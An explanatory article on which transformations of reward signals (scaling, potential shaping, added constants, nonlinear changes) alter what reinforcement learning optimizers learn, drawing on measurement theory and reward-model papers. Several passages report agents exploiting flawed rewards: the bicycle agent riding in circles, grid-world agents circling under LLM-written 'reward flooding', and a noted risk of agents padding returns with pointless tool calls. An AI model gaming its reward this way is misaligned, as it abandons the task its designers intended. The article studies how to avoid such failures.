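# Which transformations of a reward signal change what an optimizer learns

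## What do ordinal, interval and ratio scales have to do with rewards?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training process assigns to something a system has done. Reinforcement learning changes the system so that high rewards become more common. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models.

For example, a language model might answer chemistry questions while a second program grades the answers. The grades are the rewards: 0 for a wrong answer, 6 for a correct result without working, and 10 for a correct result with full working. The model's *policy* is the rule, here a large neural network, that gives the probability of each possible answer. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. When a run consists of one question and one answer, the return equals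 the reward. The *optimizer* is the procedure that uses rewards to select or change the policy, for instance by raising the probability of answers that scored well.

The grader's designer could have picked marks other than 0, 6 and 10. The marks 0, 60 and 100 would look just as natural, as would −1, 0.2 and 1, and a designer who wanted to stress complete answers might prefer 0, 36 and 100. People who train models routinely rescale, shift, bend and cap rewards, and add several together. Only some of these changes lead to a different model. To tell whether the difference matters, one has to know what the optimizer does with the numbers and what the numbers originally meant. About eighty years ago, psychologists worked out a theory of what such numbers mean.

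### Scales and the changes they allow

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members debated for seven years without reaching agreement. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been their test case, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes them by which changes to a scale's values leave it able to serve every purpose it served before. Measurement theorists now call these changes *admissible transformations*.

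An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. For example, a mineral that scratches another gets a higher hardness number, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary zero and unit, but ratios of differences are meaningful. A *ratio scale*, such as mass, has a real zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. Stevens also had a nominal scale, for labels such as the numbers on football shirts, but it is of little use as a reward. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines all of these exactly and includes a less familiar kind, the *difference scale*, which has an arbitrary zero and a fixed unit. A golf score against par is an example, because changing par shifts every score by the same amount but the unit is still one stroke.

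| Scale | Admissible transformations | A statement that stays true under all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing (monotone) change | A scored higher than B |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 (positive affine) | A beat B by twice as much as B beat C |
| Difference | x becomes x + b | A beat B by 3 |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | A scored twice as much as B |

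To tell which row applies, one has to know not only the numerals but also which facts about the world they represent, as Suppes and Zinnes stress. The marks 0, 6 and 10 form an ordinal scale if the designer meant only "bad, better, best", but an interval scale if the designer also meant that improving from a wrong answer to a bare result is worth one and a half times as much as improving from a bare result to a full solution.

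Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. In their example, one day reaches 100 degrees Fahrenheit and a later day reaches 110, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same days reach 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15, so whether the later day was "1.10 times as hot" depends on the scale. A ratio between two temperature differences, however, is the same on both scales. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives the example of someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times what they weighed a year ago, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

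### A sure 6 against an even chance of 0 or 10

Suppose the chemistry model gets a hard question. A cautious policy always gives the bare result and scores 6. A bold policy attempts the full solution, scoring 10 if it is right, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. A typical reinforcement learning optimizer searches for the policy with the highest average return, which here is the average mark.

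| Marks | Cautious | Bold | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: 0, 6, 10 | 6 | 5 | cautious |
| 2x + 3: 3, 15, 23 | 15 | 13 | cautious |
| x²: 0, 36, 100 | 36 | 50 | bold |

All three sets of marks put the answers in the same order, but the last set reverses the choice. (Squaring keeps the order only because no mark is negative. It would put −5 above 4.) The average of ax + b is a times the average of x, plus b, so a positive affine transformation keeps the same policy ahead. The b doesn't affect the comparison because it enters each average exactly once, which need not hold when rewards add up over runs of different lengths. Squaring changes the gaps between neighbouring marks from 6 and 4 to 36 and 64, which makes the top mark worth gambling for.

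One can work out exactly which choices flip. Let the bold policy succeed with probability p, and let f be whatever transformation the designer applies to the marks. The bold policy has the higher average when p exceeds

(f(6) − f(0)) / (f(10) − f(0)).

With the original marks this break-even point is 0.6. After 2x + 3 it is 12/20, which is still 0.6. After squaring it is 0.36, so the optimizer changes its choice only when p is between 0.36 and 0.6. A different monotone transformation could put the break-even point anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. So if the marks carry only an order, they don't determine whether the model should be cautious or bold, and the choice made by an optimizer that maximizes their average will depend on which numerals someone happened to pick.

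This is why maximizing an average requires at least an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes show that comparing two means is meaningful on an interval scale. Roberts and colleagues add that the comparison is meaningless on an ordinal scale, although comparing medians is still allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar pair of gambles, an even chance of 2 or 4 and an even chance of 0 or 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average.

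People can mostly report only that they like one thing better than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using gambles to get interval-scale numbers. For example, the designer might say that getting a bare result for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of a full solution and a one-quarter chance of a wrong answer. The bare result then belongs three quarters of the way up the scale, and its mark should have been 7.5.

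Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this works. Call a set of outcomes with stated probabilities a lottery. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, places four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
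- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse a preference.

The preferences meet these conditions if and only if one can assign numbers to the outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Those numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, and this uniqueness matters most for rewards. A policy that sometimes earns 10 and sometimes 0 is a lottery over marks, so two sets of marks rank all possible one-answer policies the same way exactly when one set is a positive affine transformation of the other. The result applies to one set of preferences at a time. It doesn't establish a common unit for two people or two graders, so adding their scores is a separate problem.

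*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is a paper title that carries the same construction into reinforcement learning.

The 2022 paper gives an algorithm for computing rewards from preferences that satisfy five axioms. The algorithm sorts the outcomes from worst to best, searches for the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that is equally preferred to each outcome, and computes the rewards from those mixtures.

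People's preferences do not always meet the four conditions. In a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u(x) is the number that represents how much someone values receiving $x, the first choice requires 0.34u(2400) to be greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No assignment of rewards can therefore make an optimizer that maximizes average reward reproduce both choices. The optimizer's own ranking of lotteries always meets the four conditions because it is based on averages, but the preferences that the reward is meant to represent may not.

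### A test for pairing scores with optimizers

An optimizer is *invariant* to a transformation when it gives the same result before and after. A setup is sound when the optimizer is invariant to every transformation that the score's meaning permits. Ordinal marks with an average-maximizing optimizer fail this test, because squaring non-negative marks preserves their order but can change which option has the highest average. Interval marks pass in the one-answer case. Difference-scale and ratio-scale marks pass too, since a shift or a change of unit is also a positive affine transformation.

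An optimizer can pass this test even if it ignores more changes to the marks than their meaning permits. It then wastes information, but the outcome isn't arbitrary. For example, sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest mark uses only the order of the marks, so it is sound with any of the four scales, even if the marks contain more information.

An unsound setup can therefore become sound with either scores that carry more information or an optimizer that uses less. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) observes that mainstream reinforcement learning treats reward like cardinal utility, a quantity one can measure and add up, although rankings are often much easier to get. Even professional chess players struggle to put a number on a position, while a beginner can judge who won. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) changes the optimizer. It records how often each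 action earns each grade, and compares actions by the probability that one earns a better grade than another. By that measure, the sure 6 and the even chance of 0 or 10 tie, both before and after squaring. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats human ratings as ordinal at an earlier stage, when a system learns a reward function from them.

Soundness is a modest property. A grader can measure the wrong thing on a flawless interval scale.

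Statisticians have disputed Stevens's typology since the 1950s. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) collects their objections. Percentages fit none of the types, because their ends are fixed at 0 and 100 and they can't be shifted arbitrarily. In a satirical story by Frederic Lord, a statistician averages football shirt numbers, which are only labels, to test whether the freshmen had received suspiciously low ones. John Tukey thought it dangerous to treat every scale that falls short of a perfect interval scale as merely ordinal. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results.

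Most of this criticism is aimed at a rule about which statistics a researcher may compute, and it has less force against the test above. Louis Guttman, whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote, complained that people ask what is permitted before they have said what quantity they want to minimize. In training, someone has already chosen that quantity, so whether the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of numerals is a mathematical question. Tukey's point still applies. If the designer's real break-even point for the bare result is 0.58 and the marks imply 0.6, the optimizer goes wrong only on gambles whose chance of success falls between the two, and few people would discard the marks over so small an error.

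### Three things an optimizer can be said to learn

"The same result" can mean the same best policy, the same ranking of all policies, or the same path and speed of training. A transformation may preserve one of these and change another.

If the chemistry example also includes an expert policy that produces the full solution every time, that policy has the highest average under all three scorings (10 with the original marks, 23 after 2x + 3 and 100 after squaring). Squaring therefore doesn't change which policy is best, but it swaps the order of the cautious and bold policies below it. The swap may not matter in the end if the optimizer can reach the expert policy. But a model too weak to solve the question reliably will end up with one of the other two, and squaring changes which one.

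A transformation can change the path of training even when it preserves the whole ranking. Suppose the model chooses the bold policy with probability q and the cautious one otherwise, and the optimizer adjusts q in proportion to the slope of the average reward. With the original marks, the average is 6 − q, with a slope of −1. After 2x + 3, it is 15 − 2q, with a slope of −2, so each adjustment is twice as large. After squaring, it is 36 + 14q, so q moves in the opposite direction. Starting from q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, three updates reduce q to 0.2 under the original marks and to 0 under 2x + 3. Both runs lead to the same policy, but stopping them after three updates produces different models.

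## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged in a task of many steps?

The chemistry model earned one mark for one answer. A robot crossing a room, or a language model editing files and running tests, can earn a reward at every step, and the optimizer maximizes the sum of these rewards. A change that looks harmless on a single step may add different amounts to the totals of different runs.

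The usual mathematical model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Some tasks have *terminal states*, which end the run. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average return.

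A world with two rooms and a goal can show most of what can go wrong. The system starts in room A and can only walk from there to room B. From B it can walk back to A or step to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other moves give 0, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal gives the reward on the second step, for a return of 0.9. Going back to A once before stepping to the goal delays the reward until the fourth step, for a return of 0.729. Walking back and forth forever gives a return of 0.

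### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Adding rewards can change that ranking. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

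*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair often enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

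Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such hints safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each state nearer the goal, so a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. A move forward and a move back together earn −2, as they did under the original reward.

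The same cancellation happens along any run. Over three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum over a run, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the total after T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends in a terminal state, the first term is zero as long as the designer gave that state a potential of 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Since no policy controls the starting state, every policy's average return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including which is best, stays the same.

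In the two-room world, suppose Φ is 1 in A, 3 in B and 0 at the goal. The reward is now 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 for walking from A to B, 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 for walking back, and 1 − 3 = −2 for stepping to the goal. The direct route has a return of 1.7 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.1, and walking back and forth forever has a return of −1. Both returns are exactly 1 lower than before, so the direct route still leads by 0.9, even though the largest reward is for a move that achieves nothing by itself and finishing is penalized.

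Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that under potential shaping, single steps around a loop can give a large reward, like the 1.7 above, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop. This is a little weaker than the claim people sometimes make that a loop gives no reward.

Potential shaping does change the path of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two learners that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows each action in each state. One learner receives the shaping rewards. The other receives the original rewards but starts with the potential already in its table. Wiewiora proved that the two make the same updates throughout. Their tables differ by Φ(s), as Bahrpeyma explains, so the learners behave identically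 if they choose actions by comparing entries for the same state. In this setting, the potential works as a first guess that saves time if it is good and has to be unlearned if it is bad.

The best first guess is the return that an optimal policy would get from each state, which is 0.9 in A and 1 in B. With these potentials, the reward is 0 for walking from A to B or stepping to the goal, and −0.19 for walking back from B. A system that considers only the next reward will then choose correctly. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms built on this idea. The algorithms fix a policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then adjust the rewards, without altering the underlying problem, until that policy is optimal.

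### In what sense no other addition is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than positive scaling and potential shaping may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In most particular tasks, some other changes also preserve the best policy, so the common summary "only potential shaping preserves the best policy" is false for those tasks.

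For example, a designer could subtract 5 from the reward for walking from B back to A. This isn't potential shaping, because it lowers the return of endless walking but not that of the direct route. The best policy stays the same in the two-room world, where walking back is already a mistake. But in a variant where the system starts in B, may stand still, and has to fetch a key from A before it can enter the goal, fetching the key would return 0.81 − 5 = −4.19. Standing still would return 0, so it would become the best policy.

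The theorem is about additions that a designer fixes without knowing the environment. It holds because only potential shaping adds the same total to all endless runs from a given state, as Jenner and colleagues prove. (A run that ends counts as endless if one treats the terminal state as a state the system never leaves.) Any other addition gives different totals to some pairs of runs from the same state. An environment may exist in which the system can choose between two such runs and the original reward slightly favours the one that gets less from the addition, so the addition reverses the choice.

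Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping often remains the only safe addition even with the partial knowledge of the environment that designers usually have. In a grid world, for example, they might know that the agent can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. The result holds as long as, whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, as far as the designer knows, different actions might lead to each. To justify some other addition, a designer needs more specific knowledge, such as which actions are already the best ones.

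### What has to stay the same

If the environment is fixed and known, many more changes are safe, and how many depends on what the designer wants to preserve. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which changes preserve each of several things that can be computed from a reward.

The strictest requirement is to preserve the *Q-function*, which gives the true average return after each action in each state. A change to the reward does this if and only if it keeps the average immediate reward of every action in every state. If opening a door leads half the time to a room with a reward of 0 and half the time to one with a reward of 2, the designer can give a reward of 1 in both cases instead. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible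 next states s′. Potential shaping changes the Q-function, since it lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s).

A *softmax policy* usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(kQ(s, a)), where Q is the best return available after that action and k is a fixed positive number. Only S′-redistribution and potential shaping leave such a policy unchanged. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state equally, so their differences stay the same, but scaling the rewards changes those differences. In room B, stepping to the goal has a Q-value of 1 and walking back has a Q-value of 0.81. With k = 10, a softmax policy steps to the goal 87% of the time, and if the designer doubles all the rewards, 98% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same two transformations are also the only ones that preserve policies that maximize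 the return plus a bonus for randomness. A KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, makes the size of rewards matter in a similar way.

The set of optimal policies stays the same under the widest range of reward changes. It is unchanged exactly when each state s can be assigned a number Ψ(s) such that the average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′), where R₂ is the new reward, equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before the change and is lower for all others. Ψ(s) is then the return that an optimal policy gets from state s under the new reward, and the condition means that the best actions remain the best. In room B, the return from walking back is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 lower than the return from the best action. A designer can therefore add any reward below 0.19 for walking back, or a penalty of any size, without changing the best policy.

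Such changes can still reorder the policies below the best one, as squaring did in the chemistry example, so Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Their 2023 paper did not determine which changes do so. A later theorem, given in the third row below, identifies them for environments in which every state is reachable.

| What has to stay the same | Changes that preserve it in a given environment |
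|---|---|
| Q-function | S′-redistribution |
| Softmax policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Ranking of all policies | S′-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state |

### A constant added to every step

In the chemistry example, every policy received an added constant exactly once. In a longer task, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) for a run of T steps, and by c/(1 − γ) for a run that never ends. A policy's average return therefore rises by c times its average number of steps, with later steps discounted. The ranking of policies doesn't change if that number is the same for every policy, as in a game with a fixed number of rounds or a task that goes on forever.

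For the endless task, adding c to the reward at every step is also a form of potential shaping. If every state has the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ), then the shaping term γΦ − Φ equals c.

The argument fails when a run can end, because terminal states must have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the flat potential is −2. Potential shaping would add 0.2 on ordinary steps but 0 − (−2) = 2 on the step that ends the run. This larger final reward makes up for the 0.2 per step that the system would have received by continuing. A designer who adds 0.2 to every step leaves it out and so discourages the system from finishing.

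| Change to the rewards | Straight to the goal | One lap first | Walk forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Double every reward | 1.8 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Add 0.2 to every step | 1.28 | 1.42 | 2 |
| Add 0.2, but 2 on the final step | 2.9 | 2.73 | 2 |

With the plain constant, the direct route earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28 and endless walking earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which reverses their ranking.

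A system that reaches the goal on step n earns γⁿ⁻¹ for it and gives up the constant c on every step from n + 1 onwards, which is worth cγⁿ/(1 − γ) in total. Reaching the goal is therefore better than walking forever only if c is less than (1 − γ)/γ. This limit doesn't depend on how far away the goal is. For γ = 0.9 it is about 0.11. For γ = 0.99, a common setting, it is about 0.01, so a bonus just over a hundredth of the goal's value can make a system avoid the goal.

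A negative constant instead makes endless walking worse, which is why designers often subtract a little reward at each step when they want the task finished quickly. But suppose room A also has an exit that ends the run at once with a reward of 0. If 1.2 is subtracted at each step, leaving by the exit returns −1.2, while going to the goal returns 0.9 − 2.28 = −1.38, so the best policy is now to leave immediately.

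Potentials that vary between states can also cause problems at the end of a run. Potential shaping subtracts on the next step whatever it added for reaching a state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, but at the end of a run there is no next step. Suppose the two-room world had a dead end next to the goal that gave a reward of 0 and ended the run. If a designer gave that dead end a potential of 2, ending there on the second step would add 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to the return, which is more than the 0.9 for reaching the goal.

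Something similar can happen when engineers cut training into episodes of limited length, because an episode may then stop in any state, whatever its potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, which guides learning more strongly but gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

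### Survival and early termination

Around 2018, researchers encountered the per-step constant in *imitation learning*, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In the adversarial version, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. Its output D, between 0 and 1, is high for steps that look like the expert's, and the training process turns D into a reward. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. With both formulas, the software implicitly gave a reward of 0 for every step after a run ended.

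Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the choice of reward formula biases the learner whatever the demonstrations contain. Positive rewards favour prolonging the run, and negative rewards favour ending it early. In their three-state example, which has the same layout as the two-room world, the expert goes straight to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and an ideal discriminator, the walk from A to B earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.48, and the walk back, which the expert never makes, close to 0. The expert's route then returns about 0.77, but walking from A to B and back first returns about 1.06, so even with this discriminator the learner earns more by not copying the expert.

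One experiment used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is largely to stay upright, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and it beat a system that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from the expert. On a robot-arm task that required speed, the same positive reward formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

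Their remedy was to have the discriminator score the terminal state too, and to treat the run as if the system stayed there forever, receiving that score at every step. If the score is c at every ordinary step and in the terminal state, the last step becomes worth c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ), the same final reward as in the table above. With this change the robot arm quickly learned the task. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that a task may end in several ways, only some of which count as success, and that a single learned score for "the run is over" can't distinguish them.

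### Language models that write rewards

The mistake in the bicycle reward has since recurred in rewards written by language models. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write reward functions for simple grid worlds. In one world, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the model's functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but completing the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. They trained with γ = 0.99, which puts the limit on the per-step bonus at about 0.01 for a goal worth 1. That limit is only a rough guide, since turning earned no bonus and the runs had a time limit.

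Agents given a function written in a single attempt succeeded 58% of the time on average in this world, with enormous variation, compared with 2% for agents given only the original reward. When the model could revise its function after short trial runs, guided by automatic warnings and a list of typical failures, success rose to 98%. The warning for flooding was crude. It fired when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, and it seems to have raised false alarms on another task. It's unclear how much the revisions contributed. When Wang and colleagues gave the same advice at the outset and compared one attempt with several, across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically reliable.

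It is safer to have the model supply a potential instead of a bonus. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that handles both images and text. If the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal, learning may be slower, but the ranking of policies stays the same, provided that terminal states have a potential of 0. The potential can also improve during training. For each step, the designer must then subtract the old potential of the state being left and add the new potential of the state being entered, which takes some care in systems that store and reuse old steps.

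When a designer scores individual steps directly, it matters which score is set to zero. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains language-model agents with several rewards, one of which penalizes suspicious tool calls, such as running the same command over and over. A suspicious call scores −1 and any other call scores 0. Adding 1 to every score would preserve the distinction between the two kinds of call. But if the rewards add up over a run, an agent could then keep raising its total by making harmless, pointless calls. The paper's stated reason for using only penalties is to stop the policy from exploiting this reward to outweigh the others.

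### Keeping the order of single steps

Adding a constant at least preserves the differences between step rewards. A nonlinear transformation can change which policy is best, even if it keeps the rewards in the same order and all runs have the same length. Suppose one run earns 2 and then 2, while another earns 3 and then 0. Without discounting, the first wins by 4 to 3. If the designer squares each step's reward, the first run earns 4 + 4 = 8 and the second earns 9 + 0 = 9, so the second wins. The order also reverses with a discount factor of 0.9, because the first run's total goes from 3.8 to 7.6 while the second's goes from 3 to 9.

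In the chemistry example, squaring mattered only because the bold policy was a gamble. Here the outcomes are certain, but rewards are added across steps, and squaring each one changes the order of the totals because a single 3 becomes worth more than two 2s (9 against 8). Squaring the totals instead would give 16 against 9, which preserves the order of these two runs but could still change the choice between gambles.

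The best policy depends on more than the order of single-step rewards, and the scale those rewards need depends on how runs end. If every run has the same length, or none ever ends, an interval scale is enough, because adding a constant to every step's reward or changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking of policies. If a policy can influence when the run ends, the step rewards need a ratio scale, whose zero means "no better and no worse than having stopped". A grader that rates each step from 1 to 5 has no such zero. If an optimizer adds up its ratings, even a step with the lowest mark raises the return, so a long run of bad steps can beat a short run of good ones. Potential shaping doesn't appear in the table of scales, because the amount it adds depends on the states and not on the reward's value.

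## What kind of scale do human judgments and automatic graders supply?

A designer wrote the rewards in the two-room world by hand. Engineers who train language models more often start from judgments. People compare two answers or rate them with stars, another language model applies a rubric, or a program checks whether the answer passes. These judgments become numbers, and an optimizer that maximizes an average will use the differences between them, whether or not anyone intended those differences to mean something.

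### Comparisons and their missing zero

To turn comparisons into rewards, engineers usually train a *reward model*, a network that outputs a score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. They fit it with the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, in which a judge prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

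Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x changes no predictions, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 for three answers to a chemistry question therefore fit the data as well as 50, 51 and 53, however many comparisons there are. Annotators nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, and a chemistry answer with a score of 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem with a score of 1. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. For example, doubling a lead of 1 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Within one prompt, Bradley–Terry scores form a difference scale whose unit comes from the noise in people's choices.

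Scores with no known zero point are harmless if the system can't choose its prompts, because each prompt's unknown offset C(x) then adds the same amount to every policy's average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one equals a times the other plus b(x), where a is positive and the same for all prompts, and b(x) can differ between prompts. The unknown offset can cause errors when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping only answers that score above 2, or applies a nonlinear function to the scores before training.

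*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. It argues for mixing prompts because the gaps between the compared responses are larger on average, which makes the annotations more reliable. Mixed comparisons would also tie together the constants for different prompts, although it isn't obvious what a judge means by preferring a chemistry answer to a poem.

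### What disagreement reveals

A judge who sometimes wavers between options gives information about the sizes of the gaps between them. If the judge picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gaps are 1 and 2. A judge who always picks A over B and B over C shows only the order of the three options.

Skalse and colleagues work this out for tasks of many steps, where a judge compares runs, or pieces of runs, by their returns. They assume unlimited data and ask which changes to the reward would leave the judgments as they were. (Rewards for steps that can never happen are free to vary in every row.)

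| What the judge compares | Changes the judgments can't detect |
|---|---|
| Pieces of runs, with logistic noise | none |
| Whole runs, with logistic noise | potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Pieces of runs, without noise | positive scaling and, in some tasks, other monotone changes that keep zero at zero |
| Whole runs, without noise | at least the shaping above and positive scaling, possibly more |
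| Lotteries over whole runs | exactly the shaping above and positive scaling |

In the first row, the returns are fully determined because the pieces being compared include the empty run, whose return is 0, and comparisons with it fix the zero point. When only whole runs are compared, shaping with a potential of k in every starting state lowers every return by k and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The returns therefore form a difference scale, which means they are determined only up to an added constant.

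The third row depends on the task because returns are sums of rewards. Without discounting, if a run that earns u twice ranks above a run that earns v once, then v is less than 2u, which limits how far v can be above u. If a task has no such combinations, we may learn only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Lotteries give an interval scale of returns, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests.

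Noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than perfect ones, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes the 73%. The size of the gap then has to come from how the reward model generalizes between comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this weakness.

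### When the noise isn't logistic

Suppose judges prefer a full chemistry solution to a bare result 75% of the time, and a bare result to a wrong answer 99% of the time. The reward gaps we infer from these percentages depend on the noise distribution we assume for the judgments. That assumption therefore also affects how likely a full solution must be to succeed before attempting it is better than giving the bare result.

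| Assumed noise | Gap, bare over wrong | Gap, full over bare | Break-even point | Predicted preference, full over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 4.60 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 99.7% |
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 99.9% |
| Uniform | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 100% |

The judgments are identical in all three rows, but a policy that succeeds 70% of the time should make the attempt only under the last row. Comparing the full solution with the wrong answer could in principle show which row is right, but it would take thousands of judgments of that one pair to tell 99.7% from 99.9%.

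*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) treats the *link*, the function that turns a gap into a probability, as unknown. The link must be increasing and the same for every pair, but can otherwise have any shape. The probabilities can still determine more than the order of the answers, because gaps have to add up. The gap between the full solution and the wrong answer is the sum of the other two gaps. If someone replaced every gap u by m(u) and adjusted the link to hide the change, the new gaps would also have to add up, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all gaps have the form m(u) = au, with a > 0.

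So the scores can be recovered up to one positive scale factor shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. The proof requires at least three answers per prompt and a rich range of gaps, which the single triple in the table doesn't provide. Without a known link function, the unit is lost, so the difference scale becomes an interval scale. This is enough for Kallus's goal, which is to maximize average reward under a fixed limit on how far the policy moves from a reference policy.

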